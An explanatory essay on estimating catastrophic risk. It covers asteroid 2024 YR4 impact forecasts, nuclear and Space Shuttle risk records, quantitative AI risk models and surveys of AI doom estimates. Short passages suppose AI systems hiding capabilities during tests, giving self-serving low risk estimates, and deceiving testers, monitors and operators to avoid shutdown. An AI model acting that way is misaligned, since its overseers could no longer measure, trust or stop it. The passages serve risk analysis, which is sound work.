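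Astronomers adopted the Torino scale the following year. Richard Binzel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had devised it to help the public understand such warnings. It rates an asteroid from 0 to 10 by combining the chance of an impact with the damage it would do. A 0 means no risk, and a 10 means a chance above 99% that an object more than a kilometre wide will hit (Devogèle, Hainaut and colleagues, 2025, *Rapid-response characterization of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*). New asteroids reach level 1 once or twice a year. The scale is as coarse as the verbal ratings in AI companies' risk reports, but astronomers publish the probability alongside it, so readers can see how the probability changed when the level changes.

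The highest rating so far, level 4, went to Apophis in December 2004, when the estimated chance of the asteroid hitting the Earth in 2029 reached 2.7%. Apophis is about 335 metres wide. The alarm ended within days, when astronomers found Apophis in archive images taken three months before its discovery (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026, *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*). Apophis will pass within about 38,000 kilometres of the Earth on 13 April 2029.

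In 2005, astronomers kept the scale's numbers but changed the words. Level 1, which had described events "meriting careful monitoring", became "normal". Levels 2 to 4, which had described events "meriting concern", now describe events that merit "attention by astronomers". Astronomers also added that further observations will very likely bring the rating back to 0, and that levels 3 and 4 deserve the attention of the public and officials if the encounter is less than ten years away. The new wording is softer, and it also specifies who needs to respond, whereas the old wording called for concern from everyone.

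### Three calculations and a fixed threshold

Three centres calculate impact probabilities, each with its own software, and publish them online: NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies, ESA's Near-Earth Object Coordination Centre, and NEODyS, a private service in Italy. *Coordinated Planetary Defence in action* (Faggioli, Fenucci and colleagues, 2025) describes how the centres exchange orbits, compare the regions where each calculates an asteroid could be, and discuss how much weight to give each observation.

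The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a group of observatories and analysts that NASA coordinates, issues warnings when an asteroid wider than 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. A separate group of space agencies, the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, considers ways to deflect asteroids and recommends starting to plan when one wider than 50 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting within 50 years.

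If the figures are calibrated, about 99 of every 100 asteroids that cross the 1% threshold will miss. Farnocchia, a NASA orbit specialist, told IAWN in *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* that asteroids of this size hit Earth about every 5,000 years on average and that a 1% warning is a one-in-50-year event. The two figures are consistent, since 100 warnings for each impact would mean one warning every 50 years. Astronomers can therefore check calibration from how often they issue warnings, without waiting for an impact. If they could spot every asteroid of this size in time and still issued 1% warnings every year, their probabilities would be far too high.

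### How the figure for 2024 YR4 rose

The ATLAS survey found the asteroid 2024 YR4 from Chile on 27 December 2024, two days after its closest approach to the Earth. It was between 40 and 90 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city. Because it was moving away, astronomers had only until about May to observe it, and then expected to wait until 2028 to see it again. On the first day, the three centres put the chance of an impact on 22 December 2032 at about 0.05%. Their results were within 20% of each other, but the difference was enough for ESA and NEODyS to rate the asteroid 1 on the Torino scale while NASA rated it 0. Two days later, NASA raised its rating to 1.

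On 8 January, wildfires in California closed the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where NASA's centre is based, and its servers went down. Farnocchia kept working from home in Idaho. The two European centres carried on as usual, and at this point they were more useful as a backup than as a second opinion.

Later in January, NASA put the probability of impact at 0.5%, NEODyS at 0.89% and ESA at 0.99%. The three centres were using the same observations but trusted them to different degrees. According to Farnocchia's presentation, the teams held technical meetings on 22 and 23 January to find out why their results differed. They agreed that small differences were acceptable but that "1% should be crossed at the same time". All three crossed it on 27 January, and the asteroid became the first to reach level 3.

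This agreement spared the public a confusing week in which one agency issued a warning and another did not. But it also made the three results less independent, because a team with a higher figure would have had to wait for the others or persuade them to raise theirs. The disagreement was also useful, because a reader who saw 0.5% next to 0.99% would have known how much the estimates depended on the analysts' choices.

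IAWN sent its first official warning outside an exercise on 29 January. *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) gave a probability of 1.3% and listed the regions at risk, including northern South America and Africa. The next day, the UN's space office forwarded it to member states. A new US administration had taken office nine days before the warning, and many of its officials did not know the procedure. NASA had to find out whom to contact in some agencies, but a written directive already specified which agencies it had to inform.

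The figure continued to rise until 18 February. The table gives NASA's estimates for the Earth and, once it had begun publishing them, for the Moon:

| Date | Chance of hitting the Earth | Chance of hitting the Moon |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | about 0.05% | – |
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% | – |
| 28 January | 1.2% | – |
| 18 February | 3.1% | – |
| 19 February | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| 20 February | 0.28% | 1% |
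| 24 February | 0.004% | 1.7% |
| 2 April | practically zero | 3.8% |
| 3 June | practically zero | 4.3% |
| 5 March 2026 | zero | zero |

At the peak, ESA's figure was 2.8% and NEODyS's was 2.3%. A full moon had stopped observations for about a week, and NASA's 3.1% relied on just two new measurements, one each from telescopes in the Canary Islands and New Mexico. Then larger telescopes, including the Very Large Telescope in Chile, recorded the asteroid's position more precisely, and the region of possible positions moved off the Earth. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025), dated 24 February, reported no significant chance of an impact for the next century. ESA lowered its figure to 0.001% the next day, and the centres formally excluded a 2032 impact on 8 March.

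The three centres could still have made the same error, because they all used the same observations. They tried to prevent this by giving less weight to measurements without a stated margin of error, leaving out some that relied on old star catalogues, and having more than one telescope observe in each period. Outsiders could check the results because the observations are public. Japan's space agency got similar but slightly lower figures with its own software, and *A practical re-weighting scheme of data fitting* (2026) recalculated the probability by weighting the observations differently.

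### Forecasting the forecast

NASA also simulated how its figure might change. Farnocchia took many orbits that fitted the observations so far, generated the measurements telescopes would make if each orbit were the true one, and recalculated the impact probability each time. On 4 February, when the published figure was still below 2%, he told IAWN that it would probably fall below 0.1% by the time the asteroid faded from view, but that in the worst case it would be above 20%. In late January, one of his colleagues had thought it might reach 4% or 5% before falling.

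Because of these forecasts, officials were not surprised when the figure tripled or when it collapsed. NASA's public statements were vaguer. In an update collected under *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat*, written when the probability was 2.3%, the agency said that astronomers might rule out an impact, but that the probability might also keep rising. This was accurate, but saying how likely each outcome was would have been more helpful.

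A forecast of this kind can also reveal an inconsistency. In mid-January, Farnocchia's simulations gave a 70% chance that the figure would pass 1%. Since a figure of 1% means a one-in-100 chance of impact, the chance of impact must already have been at least:

0.7 × 1% = 0.7%

But NASA's published figure was 0.55% on 21 January, and it rose steadily until the 27th, according to Farnocchia's presentation. It was therefore probably no higher in mid-January, and at least one of the two numbers was slightly off. The difference hardly matters here, but the method is valuable because it can show that an institution's probabilities are inconsistent long before anyone knows whether the disaster will happen.

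### The chance of hitting the Moon

As the region of possible positions moved away from the Earth, it approached the Moon. When the asteroid became too faint to observe, it had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon. Neither IAWN nor NASA's planetary defence office had instructions to monitor lunar impacts, so a probability well above 1% triggered no formal warning. Micheli and colleagues pointed out that debris from a lunar impact could have endangered satellites around the Earth.

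Most astronomers expected to wait until 2028 for an answer, but one team found two short periods in February 2026 when the James Webb Space Telescope might be able to see the asteroid. It succeeded. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) gives the asteroid's expected position, measured along the line of possible positions from the Earth, as 269,000 kilometres before the new observations, with a standard error of 23,000 kilometres. From that error and the Moon's width of 3,474 kilometres, one can estimate the highest chance of impact there could have been, with the Moon exactly in the middle of the range:

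3,474 ÷ (23,000 × √(2π)) ≈ 6%

The actual probability, 4.3%, was a little lower, as expected if the Moon was somewhat off the centre of the range of predicted positions. The Webb observations put the asteroid at about 280,600 kilometres and reduced the standard error to 720 kilometres. The asteroid will pass 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) reports that it cannot hit the Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years.

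The new position was half a standard error from the old one, so the astronomers' stated uncertainty was reasonable in this case. Whether an asteroid misses is very weak evidence about whether 4.3% was a good estimate. The distance by which it misses is stronger evidence, and astronomers can compare old and new positions in this way for every asteroid they observe again.

### What NASA learned

NASA's planetary defence office asked Todd Borzych, a US Air Force colonel on a fellowship there, to review how it had handled the asteroid. He interviewed 36 specialists and went through about 900 emails. He concluded that the warnings had followed the rules and that the international effort had succeeded, but that several groups had learned about the asteroid too late.

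Radar could have measured the asteroid's distance precisely, but only in the first few days. The three people who operate NASA's Goldstone radar in California were away for the holidays, and nobody alerted them in time. The larger Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico had collapsed in 2020. According to Borzych's interviews, Arecibo alone could have given astronomers the accuracy by 2 January that they didn't reach with other telescopes until May, and the asteroid's rating would then have had a reasonable chance of staying below level 3. When another asteroid, 2025 FA22, reached level 1 in April 2025, NASA and IAWN tested automatic alerts. The chance that 2025 FA22 would hit Earth peaked at about 1 in 8,300, according to *2024 YR4* (2026), before astronomers ruled out an impact.

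Borzych also found that planning a deflection mission when the guidelines called for it would have been premature. 2024 YR4 met all three criteria, but on 5 February the advisory group decided to wait until the end of the observing period, or sooner if the threat grew. This was sensible, since a few months of observations would probably settle the question. But the group set aside its own criteria the first time an asteroid met them, which weakens them as a commitment. It could have included the exception in the rule, for example by requiring a plan only if the probability is still above 1% when the asteroid fades from view.

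### Publishing early or waiting

NASA made few public statements at first because it didn't want to overdramatise a risk that would probably disappear. ESA released more information earlier, and a few news outlets wrongly concluded that NASA wasn't paying attention. By Borzych's count, NASA staff or NASA's information contributed to well over 100 news reports, and most of them were accurate. Journalists often asked why the probability kept changing.

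Some reports were wrong. An amateur published a fairly accurate map of the places where the asteroid might hit. A newspaper then redrew it to include several more countries, and smaller papers copied the mistake. The subtitle of the Popular Science article gives the peak chance of hitting the Earth as 3.8%, which was the figure for the Moon, though the article itself has the correct number.

The same article, written by someone who works on asteroid defence, reports that the published information was accurate but that people often didn't know what to make of it. It suggests waiting for more data before publishing, or developing measures that guide the public better than a probability alone.

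Waiting would probably not work, because anyone with the right software can calculate the odds from public observations. If officials stayed silent, amateurs and newspapers would make the first announcement. NASA asked other organisations not to publish maps of possible impact sites, but the distorted map appeared anyway. A better solution is to keep updating the figures on a public website but draw attention to them only when they cross a threshold, which is roughly what the agencies already do. NASA's centre also proposed preparing a standard page of basic facts that it could publish without waiting for approval.

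Patrick Michel, a scientist on ESA's asteroid missions, said in Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth's Defenses* that eight years was barely enough time to stop the asteroid. A mission could have succeeded, but "it would not have allowed us any error". He said officials "didn't really say" this to the public because they were fairly sure the risk would disappear. That was a poor reason to leave it out, because a 3% chance of losing a city is much worse if nobody can be confident of preventing it.

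Borzych called the episode "generally a public relations success". His evidence was mostly about press coverage, including how much credit 70 major articles gave to NASA, ESA and their centres. It doesn't show what readers believed or whether they understood the changing odds. Researchers can test both in experiments. Borzych was also reviewing the office that had commissioned him.

The question will come up more often, because new telescopes will find many more near-Earth asteroids of roughly this size. Astronomers know of about 16,000, and some 215,000 more are probably undiscovered. Specialists told Borzych to expect anywhere from several level 1 ratings a year to one a month.

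### What AI assessors could copy

The threshold is the easiest part to copy. Space agencies had agreed to issue warnings at a 1% chance of impact years before anyone found the asteroid 2024 YR4, and named offices received the warning within three days of its estimated chance passing 1%. An AI company could promise to inform a named regulator within three days if its estimate of a specified risk passed 1%. It would first have to estimate that risk as a number. It should also expect to overlook some dangers, as the asteroid agencies overlooked the possibility of an impact on the Moon.

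Governments could also have several teams assess the same AI system separately. Each team would need the same test results, records of use and details of safeguards, and would publish its own probability. For 2024 YR4, the estimates were 2.3%, 2.8% and 3.1%, so the choice of method made little difference by then. If three teams gave 0.01%, 0.5% and 5% for an AI system, readers would know not to rely on any one of them. The teams should publish their estimates before discussing them, so that later agreement does not hide the original spread.

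Forecasting the forecast would work for AI as well. Suppose a company puts the risk from a model at 2%. It is about to run a safety test that it thinks the model has a 90% chance of passing, and a pass would lower its estimate to 1%. The company should then raise its estimate to 11% if the model fails:

(0.9 × 1%) + (0.1 × 11%) = 2%

If a company announces in advance that a failure would raise the estimate only to 3%, its numbers are inconsistent. If it announces 11% and then finds reasons to stay at 3% after a failure, outsiders can ask what changed. This check applies only to estimates of the same risk. A company may well expect each new model to be riskier than the last, but it should not expect its estimate for one model over a fixed period to keep rising.

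Other strengths of the asteroid system would be much harder to reproduce for AI. Astronomers have tested their theory of motion on many objects, and have predicted where a few very small asteroids would burn up in the atmosphere hours later. There is no comparable theory of how an AI model's abilities and aims could lead to a catastrophe. Astronomers also collected 504 observations of 2024 YR4 from 63 stations in less than six months, and every usable one helped answer the same question about the same date. Evidence about an AI model seldom accumulates like this before the company replaces the model.

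Nobody stood to lose money if 2024 YR4 turned out to be dangerous. Astronomers may have a slight interest in alarm, because it helps them get staff and telescopes, but two other centres could have contradicted an exaggerated estimate the same day. An AI company has a much stronger interest in a low risk estimate and controls most of the evidence. An AI model may also behave differently during a test, whereas observing an asteroid does not change its path.

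## Engineering risk models, their track record and their use for AI

Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the likelihood of accidents that have never happened. They know roughly how often pumps, valves and generators fail, and they combine those rates. Researchers are now adapting the method to AI, where they know far fewer of the rates.

### A small event tree

Engineers use fault trees, which start with an accident and work back to its possible causes, and event trees, which start with one failure and follow what could happen next. Suppose a reactor loses its connection to the electricity grid once every ten years on average. It still needs power to cool its core, and either of its two backup generators can supply enough. Each generator has a 1 in 100 chance of failing to start. If both fail, there is a 90% chance that the grid comes back before the core overheats.

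| After the grid fails | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| At least one generator starts | 0.1 × 0.9999 | 0.09999 |
| Both fail, but the grid comes back in time | 0.1 × 0.0001 × 0.9 | 0.000009 |
| Both fail and the core overheats | 0.1 × 0.0001 × 0.1 | 0.000001 |

The core therefore overheats about once in a million years. The figure of 0.0001 comes from multiplying 1 in 100 by 1 in 100, which is correct only if the generators fail independently. Now suppose that one grid failure in 1,000 comes with a flood that drowns both generators. The chance that both fail is then:

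0.001 + (0.999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0011

The risk is now 11 times higher, and almost all of it comes from the flood. Replacing the generators with ones that are ten times more reliable would reduce the risk by only 9%, because the flood would disable the new ones too. Moving one of the old generators uphill would bring the risk nearly back to one in a million.

### How the nuclear estimates fared

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study in 1975. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the study was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex system. It put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

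In 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis examined the study for the commission. The group approved of the method but could not tell whether the figure was too high or too low. It was certain that the study had understated its uncertainty. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary in January 1979. Two months later, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted.

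The accident began with a minor fault. A valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misread the situation and made it worse. The study had concluded that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe break on which regulators had concentrated. It had therefore correctly identified the more important sources of risk, even though nobody could vouch for its estimate of the total risk.

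By 2011, the world's power reactors had run for a total of roughly 14,500 years. At the study's rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the expected number of core melts in that time was 0.7. Five had occurred, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. The three at Fukushima had a single cause, a tsunami that flooded the backup power supply, so it is fairer to count three accidents. That is one in about 4,800 reactor-years, four times the study's rate. If the study's rate had been correct for every reactor, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 4%.

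This comparison is somewhat unfair to the study, which analysed two American reactors, because Chernobyl had a very different Soviet design. American power reactors have had one core melt in more than 4,000 reactor-years of operation. The study's figure implies about a one in five chance of at least one core melt in that much operation, so the American record doesn't contradict it. But a figure ten times higher would fit that record at least as well.

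### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 *Challenger* explosion, asked people at NASA how likely a Space Shuttle was to be lost on a given flight. Working engineers said roughly 1 in 100, and managers said 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

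The record of other rockets supported the engineers. About 1 in 24 earlier flights had failed (121 of nearly 2,900). Feynman thought that special care might bring the failure rate a little below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials argued that the Shuttle was different because it carried people, so its chance of success had to be very close to 1. Carrying people was a good reason to want a safe vehicle, but it didn't show that the Shuttle was safe.

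Before *Challenger*, the Shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss, but that was too few flights to show whose figure was right. The chance of such a record was 79% if the engineers' figure was right and almost 100% if the managers' was.

The programme lost two Shuttles in 135 flights before it ended in 2011. If the risk per flight had been 1 in 100,000, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million. At the engineers' 1 in 100, it would have been 39%. The engineers were clearly much closer, but two losses are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any constant risk between about 1 in 550 and 1 in 20. So 135 flights are enough to detect an error of a factor of 1,000, but too few to detect one of a factor of three.

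The risk probably also changed over time. NASA later used a full probabilistic model to estimate it at about 1 in 10 for the early flights and 1 in 90 for the last ones. If that is right, even the engineers had been too optimistic, and the chance of 24 safe flights before *Challenger* was only about 8%.

### A method for AI in six steps

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025) describes how to build such models for AI. Most of the team works at SaferAI, a research organisation. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

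They begin by choosing scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and attack gives 560 possibilities for cyberattacks alone, so they keep a few that are plausible, represent past incidents, and cover different ways AI might help.

The second step is to divide each scenario into factors:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

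For example, 100 criminal groups that each make ten attempts a year, with a 5% success rate and $200,000 of damage per success, would cause $10 million of damage a year. If AI raised each of these four numbers by 50%, the damage would rise to about $51 million, because 1.5⁴ is about 5.06. Murray and colleagues split the chance of success into as many as 14 stages, taken from a public catalogue of hackers' tactics.

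Next, they estimate every factor for a world without AI, using statistics and reports of past attacks, and ask a specialist to check the results. To test this step, they falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This result is encouraging, though it comes from a single reviewer.

The fourth step ties each factor to something researchers can measure about an AI model. Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. Murray's team ordered the tasks by difficulty and picked about five from each benchmark.

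Experts then estimate what each level of ability would mean in practice. Typically, they estimate how likely a criminal group would be to succeed at a certain stage if the third of the five tasks were the hardest its AI could reliably do. Murray and colleagues used the IDEA protocol, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert first works alone and gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. This format is meant to reduce overconfidence. The experts then discuss their reasons in a session led by experienced forecasters, and each makes a second estimate alone. The researchers combine only the second estimates.

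Finally, a computer picks a value for every factor from within an expert's ranges, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times to estimate how likely different amounts of damage are. All the values in one run come from the same expert, because someone who is too pessimistic about one stage is probably too pessimistic about the others. Suppose one expert gives each of two stages a 10% chance of success and another gives each 90%. Averaging their estimates for each stage and then multiplying gives a 25% chance that both stages succeed (50% × 50%). Multiplying each expert's own estimates first gives 1% and 81%, which average 41%.

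Estimated risk was higher with the best AI models of October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. None of the four factors was consistently the main reason for the increase. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and offer them mainly so that critics can say which ones they think are wrong.

### A worked example with its ranges

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses a simpler model to estimate the risk that a lone attacker or very small group deliberately starts an epidemic. It compares the present with a future in which AI has passed two tests and nobody has added safeguards in response. The first test is a controlled trial in which AI help must raise the share of science graduates who can do the necessary laboratory work by 10 percentage points. In the second, a panel of experts must judge the AI's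 help with planning satisfactory.

Righetti multiplied six factors, starting with the number of people who have relevant training and ending with the number of deaths. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. The table shows central estimates, with 90% ranges in brackets:

| | Without these AI abilities | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
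| Yearly chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

The reviewers gave figures close to Righetti's, but they had already seen Righetti's analysis, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would have been.

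Righetti valued the additional 12,000 deaths a year at about $100 billion, the level of "severe harm" in OpenAI's safety framework. At the same value per life, the reviewers' additional 6,000 deaths come to $50 billion, half that level. Whether this AI would reach the level thus seems to depend on a twofold difference between estimates, but the ranges for deaths with AI span a factor of more than 250.

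Using medians as the central estimates is a less obvious choice, but it matters even more. For a decision based on expected deaths, the right figure is the average, which a few terrible results can pull far above the median. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which roughly fits the published ranges, Righetti's average with AI is nearly 60,000 deaths a year, compared with a median of 14,000. The additional deaths are then far above the $100 billion level in both Righetti's estimates and the reviewers'.

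### Objections from a workshop of specialists

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports on a workshop where 22 specialists discussed obstacles to building risk models for AI. One is a shortage of experts who understand both AI and the danger being modeled. American regulators had several hundred experts for a 1990 assessment of five nuclear plants, whereas Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts and recruited nine. Each of the nine had to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, for a single scenario of ransomware attacks on smaller companies.

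The nine experts also varied in how well they judged their own uncertainty. One would expect experts to give wider ranges when they disagree more with the rest of the group. The correlation between disagreement and range width was 0.8 for one expert but only 0.08 for another. One estimate was a third of the value without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked that value.

Another objection is that any list of scenarios is incomplete. The workshop's participants thought many current models may in effect give lower bounds on the total risk, because the scenarios left out could only add to it. The collider physicists instead had upper bounds, which could be far above the true risk. A lower bound can show that a danger is too large to accept, but not that a system is safe. A model's result is a lower bound only if its estimates for the included scenarios are not too high.

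The estimates may well be too high, because most models describe a typical attack on a defender who never changes tactics. Murray and colleagues left out new defences because they thought attackers would probably adopt AI faster than defenders. This omission tends to raise their estimates, while the missing scenarios lower them, and nobody knows which effect is larger. Attackers also change tactics, so a model of this year's attacks may be out of date by next year.

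As with the flood in the event tree, a single cause can affect several stages in an AI risk model. An AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping the malware avoid detection, so the chances of success at different stages rise together. With *n* factors, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs might be linked, or 10 pairs for five factors and 45 for ten. Most risk models treat the factors as independent because estimating so many links is impractical. Murray and colleagues address part of the problem by asking for the probability of success at each stage, assuming the previous stage succeeded.

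The most important shared cause may be the capability tests. Suppose testers fail to bring out an AI model's full ability, or the model hides it, so experts estimate a 30% chance of success at each of an attack's four stages when the correct figure is 60%. The estimated chance that the whole attack succeeds is then 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, when it should be 0.6⁴, or 13%. An error of a factor of two at each stage makes the total wrong by a factor of 16. Murray and colleagues expect that if the risk models included this possibility, it would matter more than any other factor.

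Validation is the hardest problem, because the catastrophes have not happened. Researchers can still test parts of a model, for instance by predicting how much AI will help novices with a certain task and then running a trial. Murray and colleagues also suggest comparing predictions with crime statistics. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and none appears, something in the model is probably wrong. An increase that matches the prediction would be weaker evidence that the model is right, since AI and cybercrime are both changing quickly and damage could rise for other reasons.

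The workshop's participants suggested building several different models and checking whether they rank safeguards in the same order, even if their total risk estimates disagree. The nuclear record supports this. The Reactor Safety Study's estimate of total risk was unreliable, but regulators would have been better prepared for Three Mile Island if they had acted on the study's warning about small leaks.

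### Language models as experts

Murray and colleagues had human estimates for only one of their nine scenarios. For the other eight, they had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer the questions five times in the roles of five different security specialists. If such simulated experts are reliable, a panel that takes months to organise could take hours, and researchers could repeat it whenever the evidence changes.

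*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested the idea on questions with known answers. Simulated panels received the success rates of various AI agents on three security benchmarks and had to predict a missing one. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other agents. Two of the benchmarks came out after the models' training cutoff, so the models were probably not recalling the answers.

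Lorenz and Fritz also asked the models how much AI would help someone develop malware, using questions that two panels of human experts had already answered. GPT-5.1 differed from one human panel by an average of 5 percentage points, and Opus 4.1 differed from the same panel by 12.8 points. The two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 points.

Repeating a panel can also reveal badly worded questions. In a ransomware study, the simulated experts estimated much lower ransom payments than the human experts did. The instructions listed both the share of victims who pay, 30%, and the amount they pay, $550,000. Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two, although the question was only about the amount. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question, GPT-5.1's estimates stayed within 6% of the human median.

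The simulated experts were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. Depending on the benchmark, their plausible ranges contained the correct answer only 39–80% of the time. The Lewis group had likewise criticised the Reactor Safety Study for understating its uncertainty. The simulated experts also disagreed more with humans about distant events and about quantities with no natural maximum. For the rise in sea level from melting ice sheets by 2050 under strong warming, both models gave a median of about 65 millimetres, compared with 120 from human experts.

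Five simulated experts are also far from five independent opinions. In the ransomware study, estimates from the same model playing different roles differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round, and by 0.5 after each role had seen a summary of the others' answers. Estimates from different models playing the same role differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. Using another company's model is therefore a better way to get a second opinion than adding another simulated specialist.

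The cyberattack models show how these weaknesses affect an estimate of total risk. In the scenario that both human and simulated experts assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The formula multiplies three such quantities, so halving each one cuts the total to an eighth. For some levels of AI ability, the increase in total risk was more than ten times as large with the human experts' estimates as with the simulated experts'. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted that a more capable AI would help less than a weaker one.

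The same weakness may explain why AI appeared to reduce the risk in two of the nine scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' belief that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But the simulated experts also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the estimates without AI, which removed the rare, very large losses and lowered the average.

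Newer models may do better on all of this. But skill at predicting benchmark scores, which often fall between the scores of similar agents, is weak evidence that a model can estimate the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe. Asking AI models how dangerous AI models are is also circular, and a model pursuing its own aims might have a reason to give a low answer. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* therefore recommends combining simulated experts with human oversight. Simulated experts seem most useful for finding unclear questions and showing which assumptions matter, and least useful for setting the width of the final range.

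### Why misuse is easier to model than loss of control

All the worked examples so far are about people who misuse AI. Criminals and terrorists existed before AI, so researchers can start with the rate of attacks without AI and estimate how much AI would add. Police records and past cases show what such people want and where they usually fail. The lack of biological attacks in recent years also puts an upper bound on how common they are.

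Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it, has no such starting point, because its rate without AI is zero and leaves nothing to multiply. It also has no agreed catalogue of stages, as cyberattacks do, and no close historical parallel. Murray and colleagues still believe their method could work for loss of control, because it also involves an actor, a sequence of steps and measurable harm, but they have tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks.

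In 2017, two researchers drew fault trees and event trees for a takeover by a superintelligent AI. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), Koessler and Schuett thought such trees might be too simple on their own, because a catastrophe could involve technical, economic and political events that influence one another. They preferred methods for analysing how the controls on a whole system might fail.

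Dependence between steps is also a much bigger problem when modelling loss of control. An AI system that is trying to avoid shutdown has the same reason to deceive its testers, monitors and operators, so one cause could defeat all three safeguards. Multiplying the three failure probabilities as if they were independent would then understate the risk, as it did with the flooded generators.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five use firm requirements as well as probabilities to manage events they consider unacceptable. AI developers cannot yet guarantee how a model will behave, because its behaviour comes from training and nobody has a complete design to check. But they can set firm requirements for the equipment around it. For example,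 a company could require that the system for shutting down a model never depend on that model or a copy of it. Drawing the event tree would show where such a rule is needed, even if nobody can fill in the probabilities.

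## Forecasts and expert surveys of AI catastrophe

Risk models estimate the probability of a catastrophe from the probabilities of the steps that lead to it. It is quicker to ask people for the probability of the catastrophe itself, and this method can be used even for loss of control, where nobody agrees on the steps.

Individual estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe vary widely. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99.99%, Elon Musk has said around 20%, and Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei has given 10–25% for a catastrophic outcome. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, has said 10–20%, but he also told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Several research groups have tried to improve on individual guesses by asking many people the same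 carefully defined questions.

### Four studies

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament tested whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. From June to October, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and debate, with incentives to be accurate and to give reasons that improved other people's forecasts. They mostly failed to persuade each other about AI. At the end, the experts' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was still about eight times the superforecasters' (3% against 0.38%). Individual answers varied much more, and about nine in ten of the nonzero ones were between one in a million and 37%.

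The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues answered questions nearly identical to those of earlier years. Their median probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, was about 5%. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of them, depending on the question's wording, gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance.

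The Forecasting Research Institute also runs LEAP, a continuing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the panel's ninth wave, from May and June 2026. Panelists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The experts' medians were 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. Panelists also gave estimates assuming either slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, or rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The median for 2100 was 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress.

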